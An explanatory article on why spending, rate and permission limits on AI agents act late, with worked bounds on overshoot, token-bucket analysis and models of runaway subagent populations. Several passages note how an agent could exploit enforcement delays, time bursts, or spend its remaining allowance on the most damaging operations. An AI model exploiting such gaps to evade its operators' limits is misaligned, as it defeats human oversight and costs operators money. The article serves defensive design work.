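# Spending and resource limits on AI agents that take effect late

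## What is a resource limit on an AI agent, and why does it act late?

A resource limit on an AI agent is a cap on how much money, computing time or model output the agent may use, or how many actions it may take. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives a task, calls a tool (a web search, a shell command, a paid service), reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes or something stops it. The operator, the person or company running the agent, usually pays the model's provider by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Costs tend to climb during a run because, with each call to the model, the provider charges again for the conversation so far, often at a discount.

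Many copies of an agent often run at once. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let one agent hand parts of a job to parallel subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on randomly drawn programming tasks, using subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost up to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent.

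Most limits on such agents act late, stopping the agent some time after it crosses the limit. Some of this delay comes from design choices, but some is hard to avoid because the operator does not know exactly what a model call costs until the call ends.

### What operators cap, and what happens at the cap

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal scheme for bounding agents and gives a fairly typical set of limits: 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of the loop and $5 of external cost, with further caps on web searches and computing time. Exhausting any one of them ends the run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent in its experiments one graphics processor, eight ordinary processor cores, ten hours and five million tokens. Tokens are weighted by price, so an output token counts twice as much as a fresh input token, and an input token that the provider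 has cached counts a tenth as much as a fresh one. Agents may write programs that call their own model, and those calls count toward the same five million tokens.

Some schemes meter many more resources. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, counts bytes read and written, processor time and peak memory. It charges each to the process that used it and to every process above that one, so work that an agent passes to a helper still counts against the agent. Operators can also cap the number of agents running in parallel, which doesn't limit the group's total consumption but does limit its peak rate.

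A budget caps a total, and a rate limit caps use per unit of time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists both for customers of its models, with a monthly spending cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on the three standard tiers and separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A rate limit can still allow a very large total. One of the standard limits allows 400,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who used all of it for 30 days would receive about 17 billion tokens. A monthly budget, meanwhile, does not prevent an agent from spending the whole sum in the first hour. Anthropic also applies a "ramp limit", which caps how quickly use may grow from one minute to the next.

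The unit a limit is measured in matters as much as its size. Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google, points out that a five-word prompt can run complex, costly operations, so requests per second no longer help to estimate the bill. A cap on requests therefore limits spending only weakly.

Limits also differ in what happens when an agent reaches them. An alert notifies someone, a throttle slows the agent down, and a stop refuses further requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* offers customers an alert, which lets traffic continue, and a hard limit, which makes requests fail with an error. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway that relays requests to model providers and can switch the agent to a cheaper model instead of refusing requests. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends combining throttles for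 sustained heavy use with stops for individual runaway sessions.

Alerts are a poor way to limit an agent's spending because the agent can keep spending until a person responds. *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) describes an alert email that arrives at midnight while the recipient sleeps and the service keeps spending. Willison argues that most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, though they may object to working applications failing over a budget. Many do not yet have that choice. In a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway agent spending in real time.

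### One model call through the enforcement loop

A resource limit on an AI agent takes effect in six stages: use, metering, reporting, adding up, decision and stop. Each stage can add delay.

Use begins when the agent sends its prompt. The operator can count the input beforehand but not the output, which the model has yet to write. As Ye and Tan observe, even interfaces that stream the answer piece by piece have generally reported total usage only at the end, although some providers now supply running counts. A provider can count output sooner than its customer can. Anthropic, for example, counts output tokens against its rate limits as the model produces them.

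Metering calculates a call's usage or cost after the call finishes. Even the price may depend on information in the response. OpenAI does not always serve a request at the service tier the customer asked for, so Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, reads the tier from the response before pricing the call, according to its *Set Up Budgets*. Some usage is never metered. Pydantic's *Spend*, the manual for a spending limiter in a Python agent toolkit, warns that when a program abandons a streamed answer partway, the provider still bills for the tokens but the limiter never records them.

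Reporting sends the amount to a counter. This is almost instant if the counter is in the same program, but billing data can take a day or more to arrive. For that reason, Google Cloud enforces spend caps using faster estimates where it has them, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. Adding up then combines the reports from every agent and machine into one total. Until the latest reports arrive, that total is a stale count, meaning that it leaves out the most recent use.

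The decision is made only when a program compares the count with the limit. The test system in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for chip design, makes this comparison before each model call and after each tool finishes, but never while either is running, so one long call can run well past the budget. To stop the agent, the decision must then reach every checkpoint, meaning every place in the system that allows or refuses requests. Even then, work already under way often runs to its end.

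Suppose an agent has a budget of $10.00 and has spent $9.90. Each of its model calls lasts 30 seconds and costs $0.30, which accrues evenly during the call. A report takes 10 seconds to reach the counter, and the decision takes another 5 seconds to reach the checkpoint.

| Time | Event | True spend | Recorded spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | Checkpoint allows call A | $9.90 | $9.90 |
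| 12:00:10 | Call A crosses the limit | $10.00 | $9.90 |
| 12:00:30 | Call A ends; checkpoint allows call B | $10.20 | $9.90 |
| 12:00:40 | Report of call A reaches the counter | $10.30 | $10.20 |
| 12:00:45 | Checkpoint begins to refuse requests | $10.35 | $10.20 |
| 12:01:00 | Call B ends | $10.50 | $10.20 |

The enforcement delay is the time from when the agent crosses the limit to when no new use can start, here 35 seconds. The overshoot is the amount used beyond the limit before use stops, here $0.50. Instant reporting and an instant decision would have blocked call B, but call A would still have overshot the limit by $0.20. Overshoot grows with the peak rate as well as with the delay, so parallel agents make it worse. If ten agents sharing this budget had each started a call at noon and another at 12:00:30, all twenty calls would have passed the checkpoint and the overshoot would have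 been $5.90.

Small tests of real systems show the same behavior. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, set a one-cent limit on two test runs at a software company, and the runs stopped only after estimated use of about $0.48 and $0.40. These figures are estimates of usage under a subscription, not invoices. The ratios of roughly 48 and 40 to one reflect the size of the limit more than the speed of the stop. With a limit of $100, the same excess would have been under half a percent.

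### Checking before an action and checking after it

In the simplest arrangement, a monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action ends and halts the run if the total has passed the limit. Ye and Tan test such a monitor on a chain of three research agents, and in one trial it halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. They count this as a success, and it was one as protection against an endless loop. They also report no violations of their rule for shared budgets across 50 trials, but that rule only requires that the budgets handed out add up to no more than the total, so the result does not show that each agent stayed within its share.

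AWS advises operators to enforce budgets with checks before each call instead of alerts afterwards. If the check looks only at past spending, agents can still exceed the budget. As Pydantic describes it, the guarantee is that no request starts after the budget runs out. The request that crosses the limit still completes, and several agents can each pass the check before any of them has recorded a cost. The cost breaker in *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's bill, also acts before the next call, so it blocks later calls without capping the one that crossed the threshold.

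Whether a limit acts late depends on whether its check accounts for the action about to begin. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a "preflight" check, which rejects an operation that cannot fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the operation's maximum use before it starts and settles the difference afterwards. With only a preflight check, ten agents can each be cleared to spend the same last dollar. A reservation prevents this by deducting the dollar when the first agent asks for it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, proposes reservation as the remedy, though it requires a trustworthy upper bound on what each call can cost.

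A limit on the number of actions needs no such estimate, because each action counts as one. A checkpoint that counts actions as it allows them can enforce a limit of ten exactly. Ye and Tan accordingly rate limits on rounds and on outside calls as fully enforceable, and cost ceilings as approximate. They also give the full rating to time limits and to token budgets spanning several calls, but these are fully enforceable only in a weaker sense. The agent is certain to stop, but a long final call can still take it past the limit.

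### When a checkpoint cannot reach the counter

Both types of check depend on a count, which is sometimes unavailable because a database is down or a network link has failed. The checkpoint must then either allow the request, which engineers call failing open, or refuse it, which they call failing closed.

Systems differ in how they handle a failed limit check. If the counter can't be read, Pydantic's limiter refuses the request, while Redpanda's gateway lets it through. Envoy, a program that many companies place in front of their services to route traffic, leaves the choice to the operator. According to Envoy's *Rate limit*, the failure_mode_deny setting makes Envoy refuse requests when the rate-limit service returns an error. In *Method*, the reference page for Google Cloud's quota interface, Google instructs client programs to fail open, meaning to let requests through, on several types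 of server error. Google adds that the server may inject such errors on purpose so that nobody comes to depend on the quota check being up.

An outage at Google shows a good reason for that policy. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields entered the databases behind Google's quota checks and spread worldwide within seconds. The record crashed the checking program in every region, and requests to Google's cloud services failed, according to the extract from Google's incident report that Willison (2025) published. Google promises to rebuild the program so that it can still serve requests when a check fails, according to a copy of the report on the status page of the company Ventrata.

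Failing open, however, removes the limit for as long as the outage lasts. The ten agents in the example above together spend $0.10 a second, so a 20-minute outage would let them spend $120 against a budget of $10. That may be a reasonable trade for a company that mainly fears interrupted service, but it is much harder to defend when the limit exists to contain an untrusted agent.

### From cost control to safety

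Containment is a newer, though not entirely new, use for these limits. Anthropic says its limits are meant to mitigate misuse as well as manage capacity. *Persistent Billable State* treats budgets as a defence against attackers who trick an agent into running up its owner's bill. Ye and Tan go further and present resource bounds as a way to hold agents accountable and keep them within limits their stakeholders accept.

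A cap is appealing because it only requires counting what the agent uses, whereas a monitor has to recognise malicious behaviour. Nobody needs to understand what the agent is trying to do. AWS recommends placing the control outside the agent's own loop, so that manipulated prompts cannot make the agent exceed its budget. If the cap works, an agent that has gone wrong for any reason runs out of money, time or permitted actions.

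But an overshoot that is harmless on a bill may do damage elsewhere. In *On-demand usage limit is not respected*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user quotes a reply from the company saying that usage can briefly pass the cap and that Cursor refunds the difference at invoice time. A refund would not repair the damage if an agent deleted a database or leaked a file. Anyone who relies on a late limit for safety therefore needs to know how large the overshoot can become and whether an agent that knows about the delay can exploit it.

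## How far can an agent overshoot a limit that is checked late?

An agent's overshoot has two sources: what it uses between crossing the limit and the stop taking effect, and what its unfinished calls still cost after that. The agent cannot use the resource faster than its peak rate, so its use before the stop is at most the peak rate times the enforcement delay. Adding the most that in-flight work can still cost gives an upper bound:

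overshoot ≤ peak rate × enforcement delay + maximum remaining cost of in-flight work

For the single agent in the earlier timetable, the bound gives $0.35 for the 35-second delay and $0.15 for the rest of the last call. The total equals the $0.50 overshoot because the agent spent at its peak rate throughout. Some resources are used in lumps, as when a tool charges $5 at once. For those, the safe value for the first term is the most the agents can use in any period the length of the delay.

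*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reaches the same bound for permissions. It proposes charging agents against a budget for each minute they hold extra permissions. An agent can exceed that budget by at most the charge for the most permissions it can hold between the time they are withdrawn and the time the withdrawal takes effect. Requests already in flight still complete. The paper leaves the length of the withdrawal delay to be measured with a prototype.

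The formula uses the longest possible delay, not the usual one. If a monitor reads the count at intervals, agents may cross the limit just after a reading and continue for almost a whole interval before the next one. The longest delay is therefore any time that reports take to reach the counter, plus the check interval, plus the time needed to stop the agents.

### Twenty agents on a $500 budget

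Suppose 20 agents share a budget of $500. Each can spend up to $3 a minute, so together they can spend up to $60 a minute. A monitor reads an up-to-date total every 10 minutes, and stopping the agents takes another 2 minutes. When the stop arrives, each agent may have one unfinished call that still costs $0.50.

In the worst case, the agents cross $500 just after a reading. They can then spend 12 × $60 = $720 over the next 12 minutes, and their last calls add 20 × $0.50 = $10. The overshoot can therefore reach $730, more than the budget, for a total bill of $1,230.

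The typical overshoot here is close to the worst case. If agents are equally likely to cross the limit at any point between two readings, the average delay is 7 minutes, and agents running at full speed would overshoot by about $430. Neither figure depends on the size of the budget.

Three dollars a minute is a high spending rate for one agent. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running teams of coding agents, reports a runaway agent that used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it, and estimates that ten or more such agents could pass $100 an hour, or about $0.17 a minute each. Twenty agents at that rate would spend about $40 in 12 minutes, so most of the problem in the example comes from the high peak rate.

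A delay of about 10 minutes, by contrast, is realistic. Google's spend caps on its Gemini models take about that long to act, and customers are responsible for the excess, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. Budgets for agents on the data platform Snowflake can take up to eight hours to act, according to Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*. An eight-hour delay would let the 20 agents spend $28,800.

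In-flight work adds only $10 in the example because each agent runs one cheap call at a time. It can add more when a system accepts a large amount of work at once. Anthropic's *Batch processing* warns that batches, which are sets of requests submitted together, may go slightly over a spending limit because so many requests run concurrently. A thousand unfinished requests at $0.50 each would add $500 to the bound, no matter how quickly the operator stopped new ones.

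The maximum cost of a call can also be hard to know. According to *Token Budgets*, providers of reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the customer's cap on output length does not cover. Even for other models, the paper's default method of estimating a safe maximum sets aside four to six times what calls actually cost. An operator who enters a typical cost of $0.50 per call therefore gets only an estimate of the in-flight term, and the actual amount could be higher.

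### Why the peak rate matters and the average does not

The overshoot depends on how fast the agents spend during the 12 minutes after the crossing. If all 20 are running at full speed then, the overshoot is $730, even if together they average only $10 a minute over the day. Using that average in the formula would give a maximum of $130, which is too low because the average includes quiet hours.

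Agents are also more likely to cross a limit during a burst than at a quiet moment, because they spend much of their money in bursts. Suppose the group averages $10 a minute by spending $60 a minute for a tenth of the time and about $4.40 a minute otherwise. Bursts then account for 60% of its spending, so a budget that runs out at an arbitrary dollar has a 60% chance of running out during a burst, although bursts fill only 10% of the day. This happens even if the agents don't know about the limit, and an agent that timed its bursts deliberately could make the overshoot worse.

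Online advertising shows the same effect. DoorDash, a delivery company, charges an advertiser when a shopper clicks on an ad and then places an order. It stops showing the ad once the advertiser reaches a daily spending goal, but orders from earlier clicks keep arriving. Garg, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Smart Fast Finish* that large campaigns overspent by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024 and by nearly 25% in the first week of June. One cause was that DoorDash spent whatever remained as fast as possible in the final hours of the day, so many clicks had not yet led to orders when a campaign hit its goal.

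DoorDash then started this final sprint later for campaigns with a history of overspending, and phased it in gradually. In a one-week trial, the average excess fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Garg and colleagues caution that trials on advertisers have too few participants to reach statistical significance easily. The bound does predict a decrease, since the trial changed how fast campaigns spent near the goal but left the goal the same.

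Past averages are a particularly weak guide for AI agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models on 500 programming tasks, with four runs per model on each task. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. When asked to predict their own use before starting, the models consistently guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39. These figures cover whole runs rather than spending per minute, so they don't give a peak rate, but they suggest that an operator should not estimate one from a typical run or from the agent's own forecast.

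Imposing a peak rate is safer than estimating one. A provider's cap on tokens per minute limits the rate for each account, and a cap on parallel agents limits it for a group if each agent's speed is also capped. Codex allows six open agent threads by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. If six agents ran in the example instead of 20, the largest overshoot would fall from $730 to $219, with no change to the monitor.

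### Leaving a safety margin

An operator can keep the total within the true limit by stopping the agents early. The safety margin has to be at least as large as the greatest possible overshoot:

trigger = limit − (peak rate × enforcement delay + maximum remaining cost of in-flight work)

For the 20 agents this gives $500 − $730 = −$230, so no trigger can guarantee the $500 limit. Even if the monitor halted the agents as soon as it recorded one cent of spending, they could spend $600 before the first reading and another $130 before everything stopped.

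If the monitor reads the total every minute and needs one minute to stop the agents, the delay falls to 2 minutes. The largest overshoot is then 2 × $60 + $10 = $130, and the operator can set the trigger at $370.

| Arrangement | Peak rate | Delay | In flight | Largest overshoot | Trigger for a $500 limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 agents, check every 10 min, 2 min to stop | $60/min | 12 min | $10 | $730 | none |
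| 6 agents, check every 10 min, 2 min to stop | $18/min | 12 min | $3 | $219 | $281 |
| 20 agents, check every min, 1 min to stop | $60/min | 2 min | $10 | $130 | $370 |
| 6 agents, check every min, 1 min to stop | $18/min | 2 min | $3 | $39 | $461 |
| 20 agents, instant check and stop | $60/min | 0 min | $10 | $10 | $490 |

These triggers rely on the monitor counting all of the group's spending. If many checkpoints each keep their own stale count, the margin must also cover the spending missing from those counts.

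A margin that protects against a burst of spending leaves part of the budget unused when no burst happens. If the 20 agents are spending only $10 a minute when they reach the $370 trigger, they will finish at $400 at most, at least $100 under budget. That unused money is a reason to shorten the delay before widening the margin.

Google Cloud advises customers to consider a budget "slightly below your absolute limit" because spend caps do not act instantly. A small margin is enough if a customer's peak spending over the delay is small compared with the budget. With a delay of 10 minutes, the 20 agents in the example would need a margin of $610 below their limit.

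Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting* describes how engineers at Pinterest use a margin that changes with the amount of work in progress. Their system stops showing an advertiser's ads when actual spending plus estimated in-flight spending exceeds the daily budget. They estimate in-flight spending from the price of each ad already sent out and the historical chance that a user will see it and, if the advertiser pays by the click, click on it. This margin leaves less of the budget unused than a fixed one because it shrinks when little is in progress. But it covers only the expected cost, so an unusually high number of clicks can still take the advertiser past the limit. To guarantee that agents stay within a limit, an operator would have to count every unfinished call at its maximum price.

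### When agents can start more agents

The calculations so far assume that the peak rate has a ceiling, but there may be no ceiling if agents can start other agents. In the design in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, every subagent has the same tools as its parent, including the ability to start its own subagents.

Suppose the group is spending $60 a minute when it crosses the limit, and its spending rate doubles every 4 minutes. After t minutes the rate is 60 × 2^(t/4) dollars a minute. The spending during a 12-minute delay is the area under that curve:

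∫₀¹² 60 × 2^(t/4) dt = 60 × (4 / ln 2) × (2³ − 1) ≈ 2,420

The agents can now spend about $2,420 in the same 12 minutes, compared with $720 at a constant rate. If each agent still spends $3 a minute, 160 agents are running by the end, so calls still in progress can add $80 instead of $10.

Growth makes the length of the delay matter much more. Over a 2-minute delay the group would spend about $143, not far above the $120 it would spend without growth. Over 24 minutes it would spend about $21,800, nine times as much as over 12 minutes.

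A larger budget doesn't help much either. If a group has doubled steadily since it started, it will spend at least seven times as much over the next three doublings as it has spent so far. To stay within budget with a 12-minute delay, the operator would have to trigger the stop before the group had used an eighth of the budget.

The number of agents can keep growing even when most requests to start new ones are refused. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models this growth the way epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent makes a certain number of attempts to start others, and the surrounding software approves each attempt with a fixed probability. The population eventually dies out if each agent starts an average of one new agent or fewer, but may grow without limit if the average is higher.

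With eight attempts per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of 12.5%. Takashita simulated a rate of about 13.8%, and 21% of the runs reached 100,000 agents even though the software refused about 86% of requests. When agents averaged three approved starts each, the populations that reached 100,000 did so in a median of 11 generations. Real approval decisions are unlikely to be independent of one another, but the result shows why a low approval rate is a poor substitute for a cap on the total number of agents.

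A cap on the total number of starts limits the population at any approval rate, because every agent needs a start. Takashita tested a cap of 4,096 on a population that otherwise escaped in 90% of runs. With the cap, the population never reached 100,000 agents, as the cap guaranteed. A checkpoint can enforce this cap exactly, as it can any limit on the number of actions. The cap makes the peak spending rate finite again, but that rate may still be too high. At $3 a minute each, 4,096 agents could spend about $12,300 a minute.

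Some systems instead cap depth, the number of generations of agents that can descend from the first. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* sets a default of three. A depth cap alone still allows a large group, because if every agent starts ten others, three generations contain 1,110 subagents. Codex also caps depth, at one by default, but its cap of six open threads directly limits how many agents can spend at once.

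### Limits counted in operations

Withdrawing an agent's permission involves the same delay as stopping its spending. The agent typically holds a credential, a digital pass that services accept until it expires or they receive notice that it is no longer valid. Until then, the agent can keep using a permission the operator has withdrawn. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways of withdrawing permissions by counting the operations an agent can still carry out afterwards. In its simulations, the fastest agent performs 100 operations per tick, an arbitrary unit of time.

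| Method | Bound on unauthorised operations | Setting | Result at 100 operations per tick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry: the credential lapses after a fixed time | speed × lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check-on-use: the agent's software rechecks the credential at intervals | speed × (network delay + check interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate broadcast: the issuer notifies every holder at once | speed × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
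| Allowance: the credential covers a fixed number of operations | size of the allowance | 50 operations | 50 |

The bounds for expiry, check-on-use and broadcast each equal a peak rate multiplied by a delay. The simulated counts match them exactly because the agent works at constant speed and loses its permission at the start of the run. The match confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about delays in real networks. The settings also slightly favour check-on-use, because its bound is calculated with a network delay of one tick and the broadcast bound with five. With five ticks for both, the check-on-use bound would be 2,800.

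The allowance limits the overshoot regardless of how much time passes or how fast the agent works. Each operation uses up one of the 50, and when none are left the agent must ask the issuer for more. If the issuer has withdrawn permission, it refuses. An agent that had used 20 operations before the withdrawal can perform at most 30 more. At 10,000 operations a second, a credential that lasts 60 seconds permits up to 600,000 unauthorised operations, while the allowance permits at most 50.

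This protection requires extra checks with the issuer. Parakhin calculates that an allowance of 50 adds a check for 2% of operations, and an allowance of 10 adds one for 10%. The bound covers only the number of operations, so, as Parakhin notes, a hostile agent could use its remaining allowance on the most damaging ones. Parkinson and colleagues similarly warn that an agent under their own budget can disclose a secret in seconds, so they would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

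An allowance sometimes lets through more unauthorised operations than a broadcast does. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, a bank withdraws permissions from a chain of slow agents, each with about an even chance of acting in any tick. Broadcast let through 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, and an allowance of 60 let through 32.3. The agents can do little before the broadcast arrives, so an allowance of 60 barely restrains them. In general, an allowance improves on a time limit only if it is smaller than the number of operations the agent could perform during the delay.

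The allowance had its largest advantage in a third scenario, with an average of 16.0 unauthorised operations against 2,950.8 with expiry. That comparison is uneven, because the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so none expired during the run. In all three scenarios, Parakhin simulated at most ten agents and did not model network failures, so these methods remain untested in large deployments.

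The bound of 50 also applies to each permission separately. An agent with ten permissions could carry out 500 operations after losing all of them, and 20 such agents could carry out 10,000. To bound a whole group, the operator has to add up every outstanding allowance, which again requires a cap on the number of agents and permissions.

That sum can still be incomplete if one permission has led to others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have used a credential to create another credential, start a long-running job or prepare a transaction that will complete without checking the original credential. Cancelling the original does not by itself stop any of these. The operator has to trace and close each one, or count its remaining cost as in-flight work.

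## What does a token bucket guarantee, and what is lost when its count is stale?

A token bucket is a common way to enforce a rate limit. It is a counter of stored permits that refills at a steady rate. Anthropic uses one for its per-minute limits, and *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) lists Amazon's API gateway and the payments company Stripe as other users. Engineers usually call the permits "tokens", but they are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads and writes.

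A bucket has two settings. Its capacity b is the most permits it can hold, and its refill rate r is the number of permits added per second. The bucket starts full, and each request uses up permits according to its cost:

```
balance = b
last = current time

for each request of cost n:
    now = current time
    balance = min(b, balance + r × (now − last))
    last = now
    if balance ≥ n:
        balance = balance − n
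        allow the request
    else:
        refuse the request
```

The program calculates the refill only when a request arrives, so it needs to store only two numbers, the balance and the time of the last update. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, gives an example with a capacity of 4 and one new permit every 3 milliseconds. If a sender transmits one packet every millisecond, the first five go through. When the sixth arrives, the bucket holds only two-thirds of a permit, so the packet exceeds the limit.

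In any period of t seconds, a token bucket with capacity b and a refill rate of r permits per second admits requests that use at most b + rt permits in total. This holds because the balance is at most b at the start of the period, refills add at most rt, and the balance never falls below zero. An agent can reach this maximum by emptying a full bucket at once and then using each new permit as it arrives. With a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 10 per second, that means up to 30 requests in a second and 620 in a minute if each request uses one permit.

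Over very short periods, the agent's own peak rate may limit it more tightly than the bucket does. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, includes a peak rate p and caps the data sent in a period T at M + min(pT, rT + b − M), where M is the size of the largest packet. If p is unlimited, this is the ordinary bound, rT + b.

### Fixed windows and the doubling at a reset

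A fixed window is simpler than a token bucket. It counts requests up to a limit and resets the count to zero at set times, such as the start of each hour. But it can admit twice the limit around a reset. The manual for PyrateLimiter, a rate-limiting library for Python, gives an example with a limit of three requests per second. Three requests arrive just before the reset and three just after it, so six pass within about 100 milliseconds.

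Monthly spending caps can have the same weakness. Anthropic's reset at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an agent with a $500 cap could spend up to $1,000 in the hours around the reset if its rate limits allowed it.

A token bucket only partly avoids the doubling. Macartney points out in *Rate Limiting at the Application Layer* that a bucket can admit its full capacity plus a whole period's refill in one period. If the capacity equals the hourly limit, that is twice the limit in an hour. However, the bucket releases the second half gradually, whereas a fixed window can release it all at once. An operator who needs a firm maximum of 70 requests an hour could use Macartney's suggested capacity of 10 and refill rate of 60 an hour.

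A rolling window prevents the doubling by storing the time of each request and counting those in the past hour or minute. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan estimates that this takes 800 megabytes of memory, compared with 16 for token buckets. A rolling window still lets an agent use its whole limit in one burst.

### When the balance is out of date

The proof of the bound requires the balance never to fall below zero, and a stale count can't ensure that. Suppose the checkpoint uses the balance from d seconds ago, and agents send requests at a peak rate p, above the refill rate r. The true balance falls by p − r permits per second until it reaches zero. For another d seconds, the checkpoint still has a positive figure and allows every request. The agents use pd more permits in that time while the refill adds rd, so the balance falls to −(p − r)d. The checkpoint's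 figure then reaches zero, and the checkpoint starts refusing requests.

The three-step proof still works with this lower floor. The most that requests can use in any period of t seconds becomes:

b + rt + (p − r)d

For example, a bucket might hold b = 20 permits and refill at r = 10 per second, while the agents make p = 200 requests per second at peak and the checkpoint's count lags by 0.1 seconds. According to the Tor Project's *Network background*, a full bucket lasts b/(p − r) seconds at the peak rate. Here that is about 0.105 seconds, in which the agents make about 21 requests. They make another 20 before the checkpoint starts refusing, while the refill adds one permit. The balance is then −19, so the stale count has let through 19 extra requests.

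| Period | Most requests with a current count | Most requests with a count 0.1 s old | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 30 | 49 | 63% |
| 1 minute | 620 | 639 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 36,020 | 36,039 | 0.05% |

The delay effectively raises the bucket's capacity from 20 to 39. The extra 19 matter a great deal over a second but hardly at all over an hour. To keep the original guarantee with the stale count, the operator would have to set the capacity to 1 instead of 20.

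The result is slightly worse if only the record of use is old. A checkpoint can use its own clock to calculate the refill up to the present, even if reports of recent requests have not arrived. It then overestimates the balance by everything the agents used in the last d seconds, and the true balance can fall to −pd. In the example, this allows 20 extra requests instead of 19, but the gap widens as the refill rate approaches the peak rate.

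Capping the peak rate reduces the excess. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes using two buckets together, a small one for the peak rate and a larger one for the average. Suppose the second bucket has an up-to-date count, holds at most 1 permit, and refills at 20 permits per second. Agents could then use at most 3 permits in any 0.1 seconds, so the stale bucket would let through 2 extra requests instead of 19.

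### How later refusals repay the excess

A limiter can make up for the extra requests if it records them as a negative balance, or debt. In the example, the refill takes 1.9 seconds to bring the balance from −19 back to zero, and the checkpoint's figure shows this 0.1 seconds later. If the agents keep sending 200 requests a second, the checkpoint admits a burst of about 21, refuses everything for two seconds, then admits another burst. The long-run average is still 10 requests per second (about 21 every 2.1 seconds), but they arrive in bursts instead of evenly.

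This works only if the limiter keeps the debt. If it raised every negative balance to zero, the next burst could start almost immediately, and agents that kept sending could average several times the intended rate. An operator might cap the debt so that one mistake doesn't block a customer for hours, but the limiter then erases any debt above the cap.

Some limiters let the balance fall below zero even when their counts are current, because a single operation may need more tokens than the bucket can hold. Apache Kafka's *KIP 599 Throttle Create Topic Create Partition and Delete Topic Operations* describes such a design for Kafka, a system that passes streams of data between programs. The limiter admits an operation of any size if the balance is zero or above, then deducts all the tokens the operation needs. If a full bucket holds 500 tokens and refills at 5 per second, a burst that needs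 560 leaves the balance at −60, and the client has to wait 12 seconds. Kafka's older method, which averaged use over a window of about 100 seconds, would have blocked the client for the whole window.

Debt also helps when nobody knows in advance how many permits an operation will use, as with the output of a model call. *Token Bucket Algorithm*, the manual for the open-source limiter zae-limiter, gives an example in which a bucket holds 1,000 permits and a program reserves 500 for an operation. The operation ends up using 2,000, so the limiter deducts another 1,500 and the balance falls to −1,000. New requests must wait until the refill clears the debt.

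Repayment controls the average rate but does not prevent the burst. Macartney advises programs that borrow permits to postpone the work until the refill has covered it, because running it immediately has the same effect as a larger bucket. With a stale count, the requests have already gone through by the time the count is updated, so they cannot be postponed.

Kafka's developers discussed this weakness on their mailing list in May 2020. Tom Bentley objected that a client could still block Kafka's controller, the server that coordinates the others, with one big request. David, another developer, agreed that such a request would get through, but replied that the client would then have to wait, which would keep the average load under control. Bentley still preferred the design to having no limit, though it only partly solved the problem it was meant to address.

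### Why a budget cannot be repaid

A one-off budget behaves like a bucket with a refill rate of zero. Setting r to zero in the bound gives b + pd, so a budget of 20 requests with the same peak rate and delay could let through 40. The balance would then stay at −20, because nothing refills it. The checkpoint can refuse every later request, but it would have refused them anyway once the budget ran out, so the refusals do not offset the 20 extra requests.

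One deployed example is LiteLLM, a gateway that *Token Budgets* tested with a budget of $0.0054. After an overspend, it rejects the next call but can't recover the money already spent.

A monthly budget falls between a rate limit and a one-off budget. An operator can recover an overspend by deducting it from the next month's allowance, but not if the budget resets to its full amount each month. Even with the deduction, the operator has to cover the extra cost in the meantime.

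A rate limit cannot undo irreversible actions that exceed it. If an agent limited to 10 emails a second sends 19 too many, two seconds of refusals will restore the average, but the recipients will still have the emails. If several agents share a bucket, a harmless agent may also be refused while the bucket refills after a harmful agent's overuse.

Guan, citing engineers at Stripe, recommends rate limiters where users can change the pace of their requests without affecting the outcome. Letting a bucket's count go negative works under the same condition. A server that can handle a short burst is barely affected if an agent makes 19 requests early and 19 fewer later. Databricks, a data company whose servers tolerate about 5% excess traffic, also lets its buckets go negative. But ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* notes that a system would need a different design if every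 excess request cost money.

### Choosing a capacity for an agent

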